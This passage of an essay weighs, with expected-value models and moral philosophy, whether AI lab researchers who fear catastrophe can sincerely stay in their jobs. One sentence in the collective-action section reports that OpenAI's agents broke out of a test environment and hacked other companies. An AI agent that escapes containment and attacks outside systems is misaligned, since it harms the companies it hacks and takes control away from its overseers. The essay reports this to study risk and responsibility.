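- The observer has counted everything she would lose by going, including interesting work, friends and standing, and whatever good she thinks the work does. Her belief might itself change these amounts, since someone who expects the world to end soon may want more than ever to be where the decisions are made, or may want to be at home with her children.
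- She multiplies small probabilities by large losses and acts on the result. Elliott notes that some theories of choice add a person's attitude to risk as a third ingredient alongside beliefs and desires. Ben's departure would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a million, and a person who disregards chances that small would stay where Ben would go.
- She had the number in mind when she made the decision, or has reconsidered the decision since. Many survey respondents may have done neither.

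Salaries matter least, although critics tend to talk about them most. A tenfold error in b changes the threshold tenfold. Such an error would raise Ben's threshold from about 1 in 2.7 million to 1 in 270,000, still far below any probability he would give a journalist. Ana would stay in her job even if it were worth only $30,000 more than the alternative. The two are separated by L, which differs by a factor of eight billion and which an outsider can't infer from a job title.

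## Estimating what changes if one researcher leaves

An outsider can't see how much a researcher cares about strangers, but can learn a fair amount about what happens after a researcher resigns. The laboratory hires a replacement, colleagues cover the work, and competitors continue their own work. The net share, s, is the reduction in risk that the researcher expects to remain after these responses, and many researchers think it is close to zero.

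Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies tools such as ChatGPT, gave the best-known statement of this idea when he left Google in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because people could misuse AI, but consoled himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He gave the same excuse to Ben Lazarus of *The Spectator*, but told him that he had no real regrets and that the benefits had looked great until very recently. He saw no chance of a pause because he thought China wouldn't join one.

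When Hinton says "somebody else would have," he could mean that somebody else would have done the work at the same time, or only that they would have done it eventually. If the field had needed five more years without him, the world would have had five more years to prepare, and the excuse would justify much less than it seems to. Making the excuse also implies that there is something to excuse. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton puts the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, and nothing in the remark suggests that he doesn't mean it.

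### The replaceability argument

The philosopher William MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, turned the excuse into a general method for judging careers. He imagines Sophie, a doctor who could save ten lives a week working for a charity. If she turns the job down, the charity will hire the runner-up, who might save nine. Sophie's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what happens if she doesn't, which is one life a week. MacAskill adds in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated than this.

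MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful work. Suppose Sophie takes a well-paid job as an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives away much of her salary. Someone else would have done the engineering, so her work doesn't increase the company's carbon dioxide emissions, and because she cares about the climate, she may even find ways to reduce them. He concludes that nobody is worse off and the recipients of her donations are better off. He doesn't extend this defence to careers he calls reprehensible, such as contract killing.

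The defence requires Sophie to do no more harm than her replacement would, which is hard for a good capabilities researcher. The charity's first choice saves one more life each week than the runner-up would because the charity was right to prefer her. AI laboratories also try to hire the best candidate, and if they succeed, that person improves models' capabilities faster than the runner-up would have.

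80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded, spread the replaceability argument. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it admitted that it had sometimes implied that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It apologised, mainly because it feared it had discouraged people from taking valuable jobs. The argument shows that people make less difference than they appear to, but not how much less. If they make half as much, someone in a very harmful job still adds a great deal of harm.

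80,000 Hours gives blunter advice on AI. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024) calls the replaceability argument for harmful work at these companies "not that strong". The organisation recommends some jobs there, chiefly in safety, security and governance, but warns that most of the others speed up the development of dangerous systems. It thinks work on scaling up models contributes most to this, and work on fine-tuning and applications less.

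### What limits replacement

Let g be the share of the total risk that a researcher's work accounts for before anybody reacts to the departure. Let r be the fraction of that effect that new hires, colleagues and rival companies would restore. Then

s = g × (1 − r).

Anyone who says that somebody else would do exactly the same is claiming that r equals 1.

That is true only if there is somebody to hire. 80,000 Hours points out that employers often leave a skilled post empty when their first choice declines, because they can't find a suitable substitute at the same salary. It takes the high pay and fast hiring at AI companies as signs that these companies are short of talent. The shortage is presumably worst for the most senior roles, since few people have ever run the training of a leading model, while many could replace a junior engineer.

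A departure also raises pay slightly, because companies have to compete for fewer researchers. Higher pay draws some people into the field but also leads companies to employ slightly fewer researchers. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in pay increases the number of people able and willing to do the work by *a* percent and cuts the number companies want to employ by *d* percent. In the standard economic model of a labour market, the market replaces a fraction a / (a + d) of the person who left.

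A company with a fixed payroll has a *d* of about 1, because it can afford 1 percent fewer people when pay rises by 1 percent. If *a* is 0.5, as it might be for work that takes years to learn, the market replaces a third of the lost labor. If *a* is 4, it replaces 80 percent. It would replace 99 percent only if *a* were 99 times *d*. That could happen if companies wanted to win so badly that they hardly cared what researchers cost, but it isn't safe to assume this for the most experienced people.

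A researcher's replacement usually leaves another job, whose employer then needs someone too, and so on down a chain. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) calls this the iteration effect. A simple analysis misses it by comparing only the researcher and the replacement. If an Anthropic researcher resigns and Anthropic hires from OpenAI, OpenAI is now short of a researcher, and the industry as a whole remains one short until someone enters from outside. If Anthropic instead hires someone away from safety research, the resignation may have made things worse.

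Even a perfect successor takes time to find and train, and the delay can matter even if it doesn't prevent a catastrophe. If a resignation delayed the arrival of dangerous systems by one minute, someone whose credence in catastrophe is 0.1 would expect everyone alive to gain an average of six seconds. Across eight billion people, that is about 1,500 years of life. But a delay would also postpone any cures AI might bring. 80,000 Hours adds that slowing down now could make later progress faster and more dangerous, because computing power would keep accumulating in the meantime.

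A departing researcher's replacement may now be an AI model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in July that models were taking over more of the infrastructure, experiment design and analysis every month. A model can take over a departing engineer's coding at once, which raises r. But if a few people direct a great deal of automated work, each of them has a larger g.

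### How small the effect has to be

The example of Ana and Ben assumed that leaving would cut the risk by one part in 100,000. Here that figure is g, the share before replacement. It is not especially high. In July 2026 LinkedIn listed about 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so dividing all the risk equally among them would give each person nearly four times as much. This division is crude, since some of those people sell software and much of the risk arises elsewhere.

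Ben counts all eight billion lives at $10 million each. A third researcher, Cara, cares about strangers, but much less than Ben does. She puts the loss from a catastrophe at $1 trillion, the value Ben gives to 100,000 lives. Each researcher has a credence of 0.1 and would give up $300,000 by leaving.

| Replacement (r) | Expected deaths averted by leaving | Worth to Ben | Worth to Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
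| None | 8,000 | $80 billion | $1 million |
| 50% | 4,000 | $40 billion | $500,000 |
| 99% | 80 | $800 million | $10,000 |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | $800,000 | $10 |

Cara should leave if the market would replace less than 70 percent of her work, and stay if it would replace more. Her decision depends on questions that people in the industry argue about, such as how hard it is to find another good pretraining researcher. If she thinks the market would replace 90 percent of her work, she can reasonably stay even if she believes there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and cares about other people a good deal more than most of us do, judging by our spending.

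Ben should leave in every row. At a credence of 0.1, he should stay only if r exceeds 99.9996 percent. Because r is an average over the possible outcomes, being nearly sure that someone just as good would replace him isn't enough. If he gives perfect replacement a 99 percent chance and no replacement a 1 percent chance, his r is 99 percent and leaving still averts 80 expected deaths. Nobody knows enough about hiring to rule out the other outcomes with the confidence he needs. He could justify staying if he thought a successor might well do more harm than he does, a view held by researchers who fear that a less careful laboratory would win. But that argument relies on the good he does by staying, not on his effect being small.

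The claim that leaving makes no difference can therefore explain why a sincere person stays if their concern for strangers is limited, but not if they are strictly impartial.

### Wanting everyone to stop

Ana, who cares only about her own life, gains $10 worth of safety by leaving. Suppose governments could instead arrange for everyone to stop, which would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 2 percent and also cost her the $300,000. The drop of eight percentage points in her chance of dying would be worth $800,000 to her. She should therefore vote for the halt but keep working until it takes effect.

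Economists call this a collective action problem. Each person does what is best for them given what the others are doing, and they all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Ana can want everybody to stop and still keep working herself, because her stopping alone would have a very different effect on the risk than everybody stopping.

Companies face the same problem. Axios calls it the classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer a joint slowdown. But companies that believe their own warnings may be in what game theorists call an assurance game. A laboratory that thinks racing could kill its own staff might prefer to slow down if the others did. A rival's promise to slow down would then give it a reason to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would still have a reason to race.

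The claim that no laboratory can slow down alone is also a little too strong. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked at least two other companies, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Companies can evidently pause sometimes, though competition makes a long pause difficult.

### The July 2026 letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by AI laboratory employees, is the best public evidence that people in the laboratories want restraint across the field but refuse to stop alone. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then race "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the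 world lacks the tools to set the pace deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

They do not ask anybody to slow down now, and they don't mention extinction. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks the drafters were wise to leave both out, because people could then sign without agreeing on how bad the risks are or whether it is time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the race towards superintelligence, thinks the statement understates the danger. He says experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in that way.

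The list of signatories had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied it in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication. The total later reached 1,324, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Although Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon both signed, Coxon resigned six weeks later and Hubinger stayed.

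By that evening, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to a rough count that Mowshowitz reproduces. We can't infer from these percentages how many of the rest are unworried, because some may never have seen the statement, and others may have thought it too weak or disliked the idea of giving the government such tools.

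Seventy signatories added public comments, and several described the collective action problem. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in "a deadly race" and that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was quite afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Jeff Klingner of Google hoped the statement would make it common knowledge that everybody wanted a way to slow down, a hope that makes sense if they think they are in an assurance game.

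Other signatories were much less worried. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. An anonymous Google employee would have preferred to spend more time understanding AI "even if the risk is very low". So a signature, like a vote for a slowdown in a poll, is weak evidence of how likely someone thinks catastrophe is.

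Most of them also risked little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language. Critics who regard the warnings as marketing can fairly say that an employee risks nothing by repeating what the chief executive has already signed. Marketing explains the anonymous signatures less well, since those signatories won no personal credit and some presumably thought that signing publicly would harm them. It is also a poor explanation for the bleaker comments. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who signed, wrote in September that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down", and that the statement was meant to express this.

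### Moral replies to "it makes no difference"

People usually say their work makes no difference to defend doing it, and philosophers have mostly answered them on moral grounds. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover notes that a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber could use the same excuse. He also thinks the excuse is very hard to refute if only consequences matter.

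Glover begins with harms that are too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Later they develop scruples, so on their next raid each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. The villagers again go without lunch, as the bandits knew they would, but no bandit has done any villager a noticeable harm. Glover's answer is his principle of divisibility: if a hundred such acts together do a noticeable harm, each is responsible for a hundredth of it.

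In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed acts whose effects are imperceptible. In one of his cases, which *What Is the Point of Helping?* adapts, many people each have a pint of water that they could pour into a cart for an equal number of wounded men in the desert. Each pint gives each man perhaps one extra drop, which he may not notice, but if nobody contributes, the men stay thirsty. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts, even if nobody could perceive the effect of that act alone.

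Extinction either happens or doesn't, so it can't be divided into tiny shares like beans or water. A researcher instead changes its probability by a tiny amount. Parfit also argued against ignoring tiny probabilities. He asked what would happen if nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million risk. A reactor has many components, and if each had a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing disastrously, a disaster would soon follow. Ben's leaving would also reduce the probability of catastrophe by one in a million if nobody replaced him.

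Shelly Kagan (2011) tried to show that puzzles about whether one person's act makes a difference can be resolved by considering its expected effect. He imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is that the butcher orders one more. Similarly, most resignations might not change a laboratory's plans, while an occasional one delays an important training run by months.

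Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects to this reply. Supply chains have slack, and a buyer who knows this may have good reason to believe that they are nowhere near the point at which one purchase matters. Their expected effect is then far below the average. Large laboratories probably have similar slack. If chips and money determine when a training run starts, adding or losing one engineer will hardly ever change the date. This is a good reason for Cara to lower her s, but it isn't enough for Ben, who would need an s below one part in 27 billion.

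Julia Nefsky objects to Kagan's reply on different grounds, arguing that in some collective cases no single act triggers anything. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* argues that one person's act can still matter as a means to the outcome. If she is right, a researcher could have a reason to leave even if s is exactly zero. But we could expect that reason to affect the researcher's behaviour only if they accepted it.

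Glover thought that side effects were a more promising answer to the chemical weapons scientist. By refusing the job, the scientist is free to do something useful, which the other applicants might not have done. A principled refusal can also slightly damage the work's reputation among colleagues, which a rejected applicant's complaints about the job market would not do. And a scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive his employer every day, which may corrupt the rest of his life. This last point is a reason for caution about MacAskill's admiration for Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories inefficiently and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

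Glover conceded that an obscure scientist with a family to support may have little influence of this kind. Coxon's case shows how hard that influence is to predict. US senators were responding to his resignation post within about 48 hours. Jan Leike was much better known, but the very similar warning he gave when he left OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, a small fraction of Coxon's. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. A researcher who plans to leave with a public warning should include a small chance of an enormous audience in their estimate of s. For a junior researcher, that chance may matter more than the lost work.

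The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a harm their group does if they intentionally take part in what the group is doing, even if their own participation makes no difference. He discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that hardly any single crew affected the outcome. A pretraining researcher clearly takes part in building the system. Kutz's principle is harder to apply to a safety researcher at the same company, who may see the job as restraining the project but also helps the company sell its products.

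Bernard Williams made the best-known case for refusing, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with young children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal. George's s is negative, since the research will go faster if he stays out. Williams nevertheless thinks George has a strong reason to refuse, because the job would require him to act against the commitments that make him who he is, which a utilitarian calculation treats as one more item to trade off.

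MacAskill accepts this for George but denies that it applies to everyone in a questionable job. Some people have no deep commitment against the work. Others oppose an industry only because it does harm, so they are making a mistake if they refuse a job in which they could reduce that harm. His example is Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by resigning.

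The argument about George is about what he should do, and whichever way he decides, nobody takes his decision as evidence that he secretly approves of chemical weapons. The same is true of Glover's scientist, who says outright that the research ought not to happen. If a researcher at an AI company takes the kind of job George refused, we may think worse of the researcher, but that alone gives us no reason to doubt the researcher's stated 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

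These moral theories can also affect the question of sincerity indirectly, through what the researcher believes about them. Let k stand for how much it bothers a researcher, in money, to take part in the work, whatever difference their participation makes. Leaving is then the better choice when p × s × L + k > b. For a convinced follower of Kutz, k would be large and would presumably grow with p, since it is worse to help with work that has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone than with work that has a 0.01 percent chance. If such a person stays, we learn something about their credence even if s is zero. We learn much less if the person who stays shares MacAskill's view of the petrochemical engineer, because k may then be close to zero. A critic who relies on complicity to show that a researcher can't mean "10 percent" therefore has to know that the researcher accepts that view of complicity,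 and many people who work for large companies plainly don't.

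## Counting what the researcher gains and values

The examples of Ana, Ben and Cara put the gain from staying, b, at $300,000. For many researchers at the leading AI companies, that is now far too low. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, its 5,300 employees held stock and options worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*). The holdings are very uneven. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 early employees had more than $100 million.

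OpenAI employed an average of 110 people in Britain in 2025, at a cost of about £2.3 million (roughly $3 million) each, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). About two-thirds of that was company stock, and the average a year earlier was £1.1 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026). The office also has sales and policy staff, and researchers are paid the most.

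### How much of the money depends on staying

Only money that a researcher would lose by leaving counts towards b. Employees who resign normally keep the shares they have already earned and forfeit those they would have earned by staying. An early employee with $100 million may therefore have less to lose than a recent recruit, and another million will mean less to her. Anthropic's staff, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Many of them therefore no longer need a salary, so money is a weaker explanation for why they stay than it was a year ago.

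The size of b also depends on the alternative. A researcher who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI gives up little pay but still builds AI, so the relevant alternative is a job outside the frontier laboratories. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 in August. Some other technology companies pay similar salaries, but few can match the equity. A b of $3 million, about one year at OpenAI's London average, is more realistic than $300,000, and b could be much larger for someone who plans to stay for several years.

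Raising the job's worth to the researcher from $300,000 to $3 million hardly matters for Ana or Ben, but it matters a great deal for Cara, who puts the loss from a catastrophe at $1 trillion. If nobody would replace her, her threshold for giving up the job rises from 3 percent to 30 percent. If she thinks catastrophe is 10 percent likely, she should give up the job when it is worth $300,000 to her but keep it when it is worth $3 million. Critics who point to the money are therefore right about people like Cara, who care about others, but only to a limited extent.

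Ben's decision changes if he gives the money away. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that its best-rated charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so $3 million would save about 600 people. Leaving would avert 8,000 expected deaths if nobody replaced Ben, so he should leave. But if the labour market replaced 99 percent of his work, leaving would avert only 80, so he should stay and donate. The earlier conclusion that he should leave even in that case assumed that he would spend his pay on himself, which a strictly impartial person wouldn't do. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

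Anthropic reportedly tries to find out how much candidates care about money by asking how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted answering that they would not be happy. Others may have rehearsed more selfless answers, since some applicants spend more than $4,000 on private coaching.

### Curiosity, standing and colleagues

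In 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned of the dangers of AI in his book *Superintelligence*, asked Geoffrey Hinton why he was doing research that he expected governments to use to terrorise people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Raffi Khatchadourian reported the exchange in *The New Yorker*. Hinton was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they do it and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

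Hinton's remark shows that a person can sincerely fear what a technology will do and still work on it for pleasure. He had little to gain by making it, since the usual arguments would have made him look better. But he was talking about political misuse and thought human-level AI was decades away, so the remark doesn't show how he would have weighed a 10 percent chance of extinction.

Replaceability affects curiosity differently from harm. If someone else would make the discovery next month, a researcher who resigns changes almost nothing for the world but still loses the experience of making it. Believing that "somebody else would have" therefore lowers s but not the part of b that comes from curiosity. An observer could get some idea of the size of that part from the pay a researcher turns down. Someone who refuses a duller job that pays $1 million a year more values the interest of their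 present job at $1 million a year or more, unless something else keeps them there.

Status is harder to value in money. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) mentions in passing that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory". Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the ethics of AI, says in *Full speed ahead!* that glory and ambition probably drive Dario Amodei more than commercial incentives do, though he concedes elsewhere that speculating about other people's psychology is fraught and possibly uncharitable.

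Researchers may also value their colleagues. At Anthropic, someone who fears a catastrophe can talk every day to clever people who share the fear, and may have few friends elsewhere who take it seriously. If so, b is likely to be larger for those who are most worried.

### Private gain and shared risk

The researcher receives all of b, while the added risk falls on everyone alive. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, explains how people with normal values could therefore choose to endanger humanity. In one example, a client can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes that handing money to such systems is slowly disempowering humanity, and she cares about that, but her own purchase adds very little to the problem and saves her $9,900.

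The other example is closer to a researcher's position. Someone has to decide whether to deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off. They think there is a 1 percent chance that this model threatens humanity's existence. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career, so a 1 percent chance of losing that future matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. If they would lose more than that by calling off the project, they deploy the model, and they can do so while honestly stating the 1 percent risk.

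Grace also notes that the harm may come decades after the decision, and that many people say they don't intrinsically care whether humanity continues in the long run. These reasons apply less to someone like Evan Hubinger, who thinks AI could kill everyone, himself included, within ten years. But as Ana's case showed, resigning changes a researcher's own chance of dying so little that the change is worth only a few dollars to them.

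### Caring about strangers a little

Ana gives strangers no weight and Ben gives them the same weight as himself. Most people are somewhere in between. Let w be the value a researcher puts on a stranger's life as a fraction of their own. With eight billion strangers, and the researcher's own life valued at $10 million,

L = $10 million × (1 + 8 billion × w).

Cara's $1 trillion corresponds to a w of 1 in 80,000, or $125 for each stranger.

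We can also work out the w at which a researcher would be indifferent between leaving and staying. With a credence of 0.1, a share of one part in 100,000 and no replacement, leaving averts 8,000 expected deaths. Setting the original $300,000 against those deaths gives $37.50 each. Anyone who accepted all these figures, chose by the rule for leaving and still stayed would be valuing a stranger's life at less than about $38. This maximum rises with the gain and with the chance of replacement:

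| Replacement (r) | Expected deaths averted by leaving | Maximum value of a stranger's life if b is $300,000 | Maximum if b is $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | $38 | $375 |
| 90% | 800 | $375 | $3,750 |
| 99% | 80 | $3,750 | $37,500 |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | $3.75 million | $37.5 million |

Hardly anybody would let a stranger drown to save $38, so a researcher who stays on the terms in the first row is unlikely to value strangers that little. They probably don't accept the estimate of s or don't make decisions this way at all.

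People have some good reasons to distrust such sums. The 8,000 is an average over a million cases, and leaving saves nobody in 999,999 of them and everyone in the other. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gets the same number by supposing that a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. He calls 8,000 deaths "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he compares the sum to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, and notes that decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. He takes the result seriously but is not prepared to call the risk prohibited on that basis alone.

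By the same arithmetic, most people in rich countries place a low value on strangers' lives. Someone who spends $5,000 on a holiday instead of giving it to one of GiveWell's charities would be valuing a stranger's life at less than $5,000. Yet nobody takes that choice as evidence that the person doubts malaria kills people. AI Impacts similarly observes that people rarely send much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it.

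### Whether AI is worth a ten percent risk

So far, the calculation has included only the researcher's own pay and satisfaction as benefits of AI. Many researchers also expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone much richer, and some think these benefits are worth a 10 percent risk of extinction.

Consider a person who expects to live another 40 years and cares only about how many years she gets. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone immediately and otherwise gives her Y years, she breaks even when

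0.9 × Y = 40,

which makes Y about 44.4. AI would have to add only four and a half years to her life to make the gamble worthwhile.

Bostrom takes this argument much further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because people can stay safe by not playing, but everyone will die without better medicine. He supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in a given year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, compared with 40 if superintelligence were never built. Building it immediately would therefore increase life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be a third.

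These limits assume that a person values every year equally. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. When he adjusts for this using a typical figure from health economics, the results change only modestly. The break-even point at a 10 percent risk rises from 44.4 years to about 46.

Waiting could make AI safer, although people would go on dying in the meantime. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after it, p the initial risk of extinction and c the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay in years is

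(1/c) × ln[p × (m₀ + c) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With his death rates and an initial risk of 10 percent, the formula recommends waiting only if safety work would cut the risk by more than about a fifth each year. If the risk halved every year, the best delay would be about 19 months, and no other rate of progress gives a noticeably longer one. Bostrom's more detailed models often favour moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

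A researcher who accepts this argument no longer faces the choice that the rule for leaving describes. The one-minute delay discussed earlier would give people about 1,500 more years of life, ignoring AI's benefits. But about 118 people die every minute. If AI had a 90 percent chance of giving each of them another 1,400 years, the delay would also lose about 150,000 years of life. Unless the extra time would make AI considerably safer, Ben could then believe the risk is 10 percent, care about everyone alive as much as himself, and still think that hurrying is the most important thing he can do.

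This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and Bostrom doesn't present it as a complete answer. He considers only people who already exist. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and stressed that other important factors would affect which timing was best overall.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks what risk of extinction people should accept for economic growth. He finds that the answer depends mostly on risk aversion (γ), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, however much a person consumes. Jones assumes that without AI the economy grows by 2 percent a year and people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year.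 He also assumes that a year of life is worth six years of consumption to the average American. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction that he finds worth taking.

| Risk aversion (γ) | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

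Jones notes that much of the economics literature uses values of γ above 1. At a γ of 2 or 3, a 10 percent risk of extinction is not worth taking even for infinite wealth, but it is worth taking if AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This is because wealth has diminishing returns, while extra years of life are in the same units as the years that extinction would take away.

The rich should be especially unwilling to gamble for more wealth, since they have more to lose and would benefit less from the gain. Suppose a researcher with a γ of 2 consumes ten times as much as the average American. Jones's formula implies that she shouldn't accept a risk above about 0.7 percent, even for infinite consumption. If AI would also halve the death rate, her limit rises to about 25 percent. A wealthy researcher who thinks AI is worth a 10 percent risk is therefore probably counting on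 longer lives, or on benefits to people poorer than herself.

### People who did not agree to the risk

Häggström's main objection to the AI companies is that they are deciding for everyone else, whereas a patient decides for herself whether to have surgery. He imagines a taxi driver who sees a drawbridge starting to rise and offers to jump it, which would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would say no. The driver at least asks, while Sam Altman has asked very few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his models might endanger.

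Häggström admits that the medical idea of informed consent is hard to apply to a whole planet. If everyone had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead, and it is doubtful that people who can't opt out have consented. He asks instead for democratic consent and, in his reply to Bostrom, for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He also doubts that most people have the preferences Bostrom's calculation assumes. He thinks most people, if asked, wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

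The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction we would accept to keep developing AI, and has put his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately, because at 2 percent per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* replies to a similar argument that success with AI might end such gambles, because the new situation could be robustly safe. A researcher who believes this can accept one large risk while rejecting a long series of small ones.

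Future generations can't consent to anything, and Bostrom's paper leaves them out. In earlier work he estimated, on conservative assumptions, that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If they count as much as we do, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, instead of 8,000 if we count only people alive today. Häggström cares about future generations, but he has come to see them as an impractical detour in arguments about AI, since AI may kill people who are alive now.

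Giving weight to future people can raise the acceptable risk, because they could benefit from AI too. Jones finds that if AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as future people get more weight. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, since so many future people would live longer. That result depends on treating the certain death of 10 percent of people as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that many people think the second is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

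Ignoring the unborn is not unusual. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and not much to foreigners who are alive today. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one. So a researcher can believe the risk is 10 percent and still think it worth taking because they leave some people out of the calculation. Häggström would say that the researcher is wronging everyone they haven't asked, but his objection applies only if the risk is real and the researcher knows about it.

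### Room for a life of one's own

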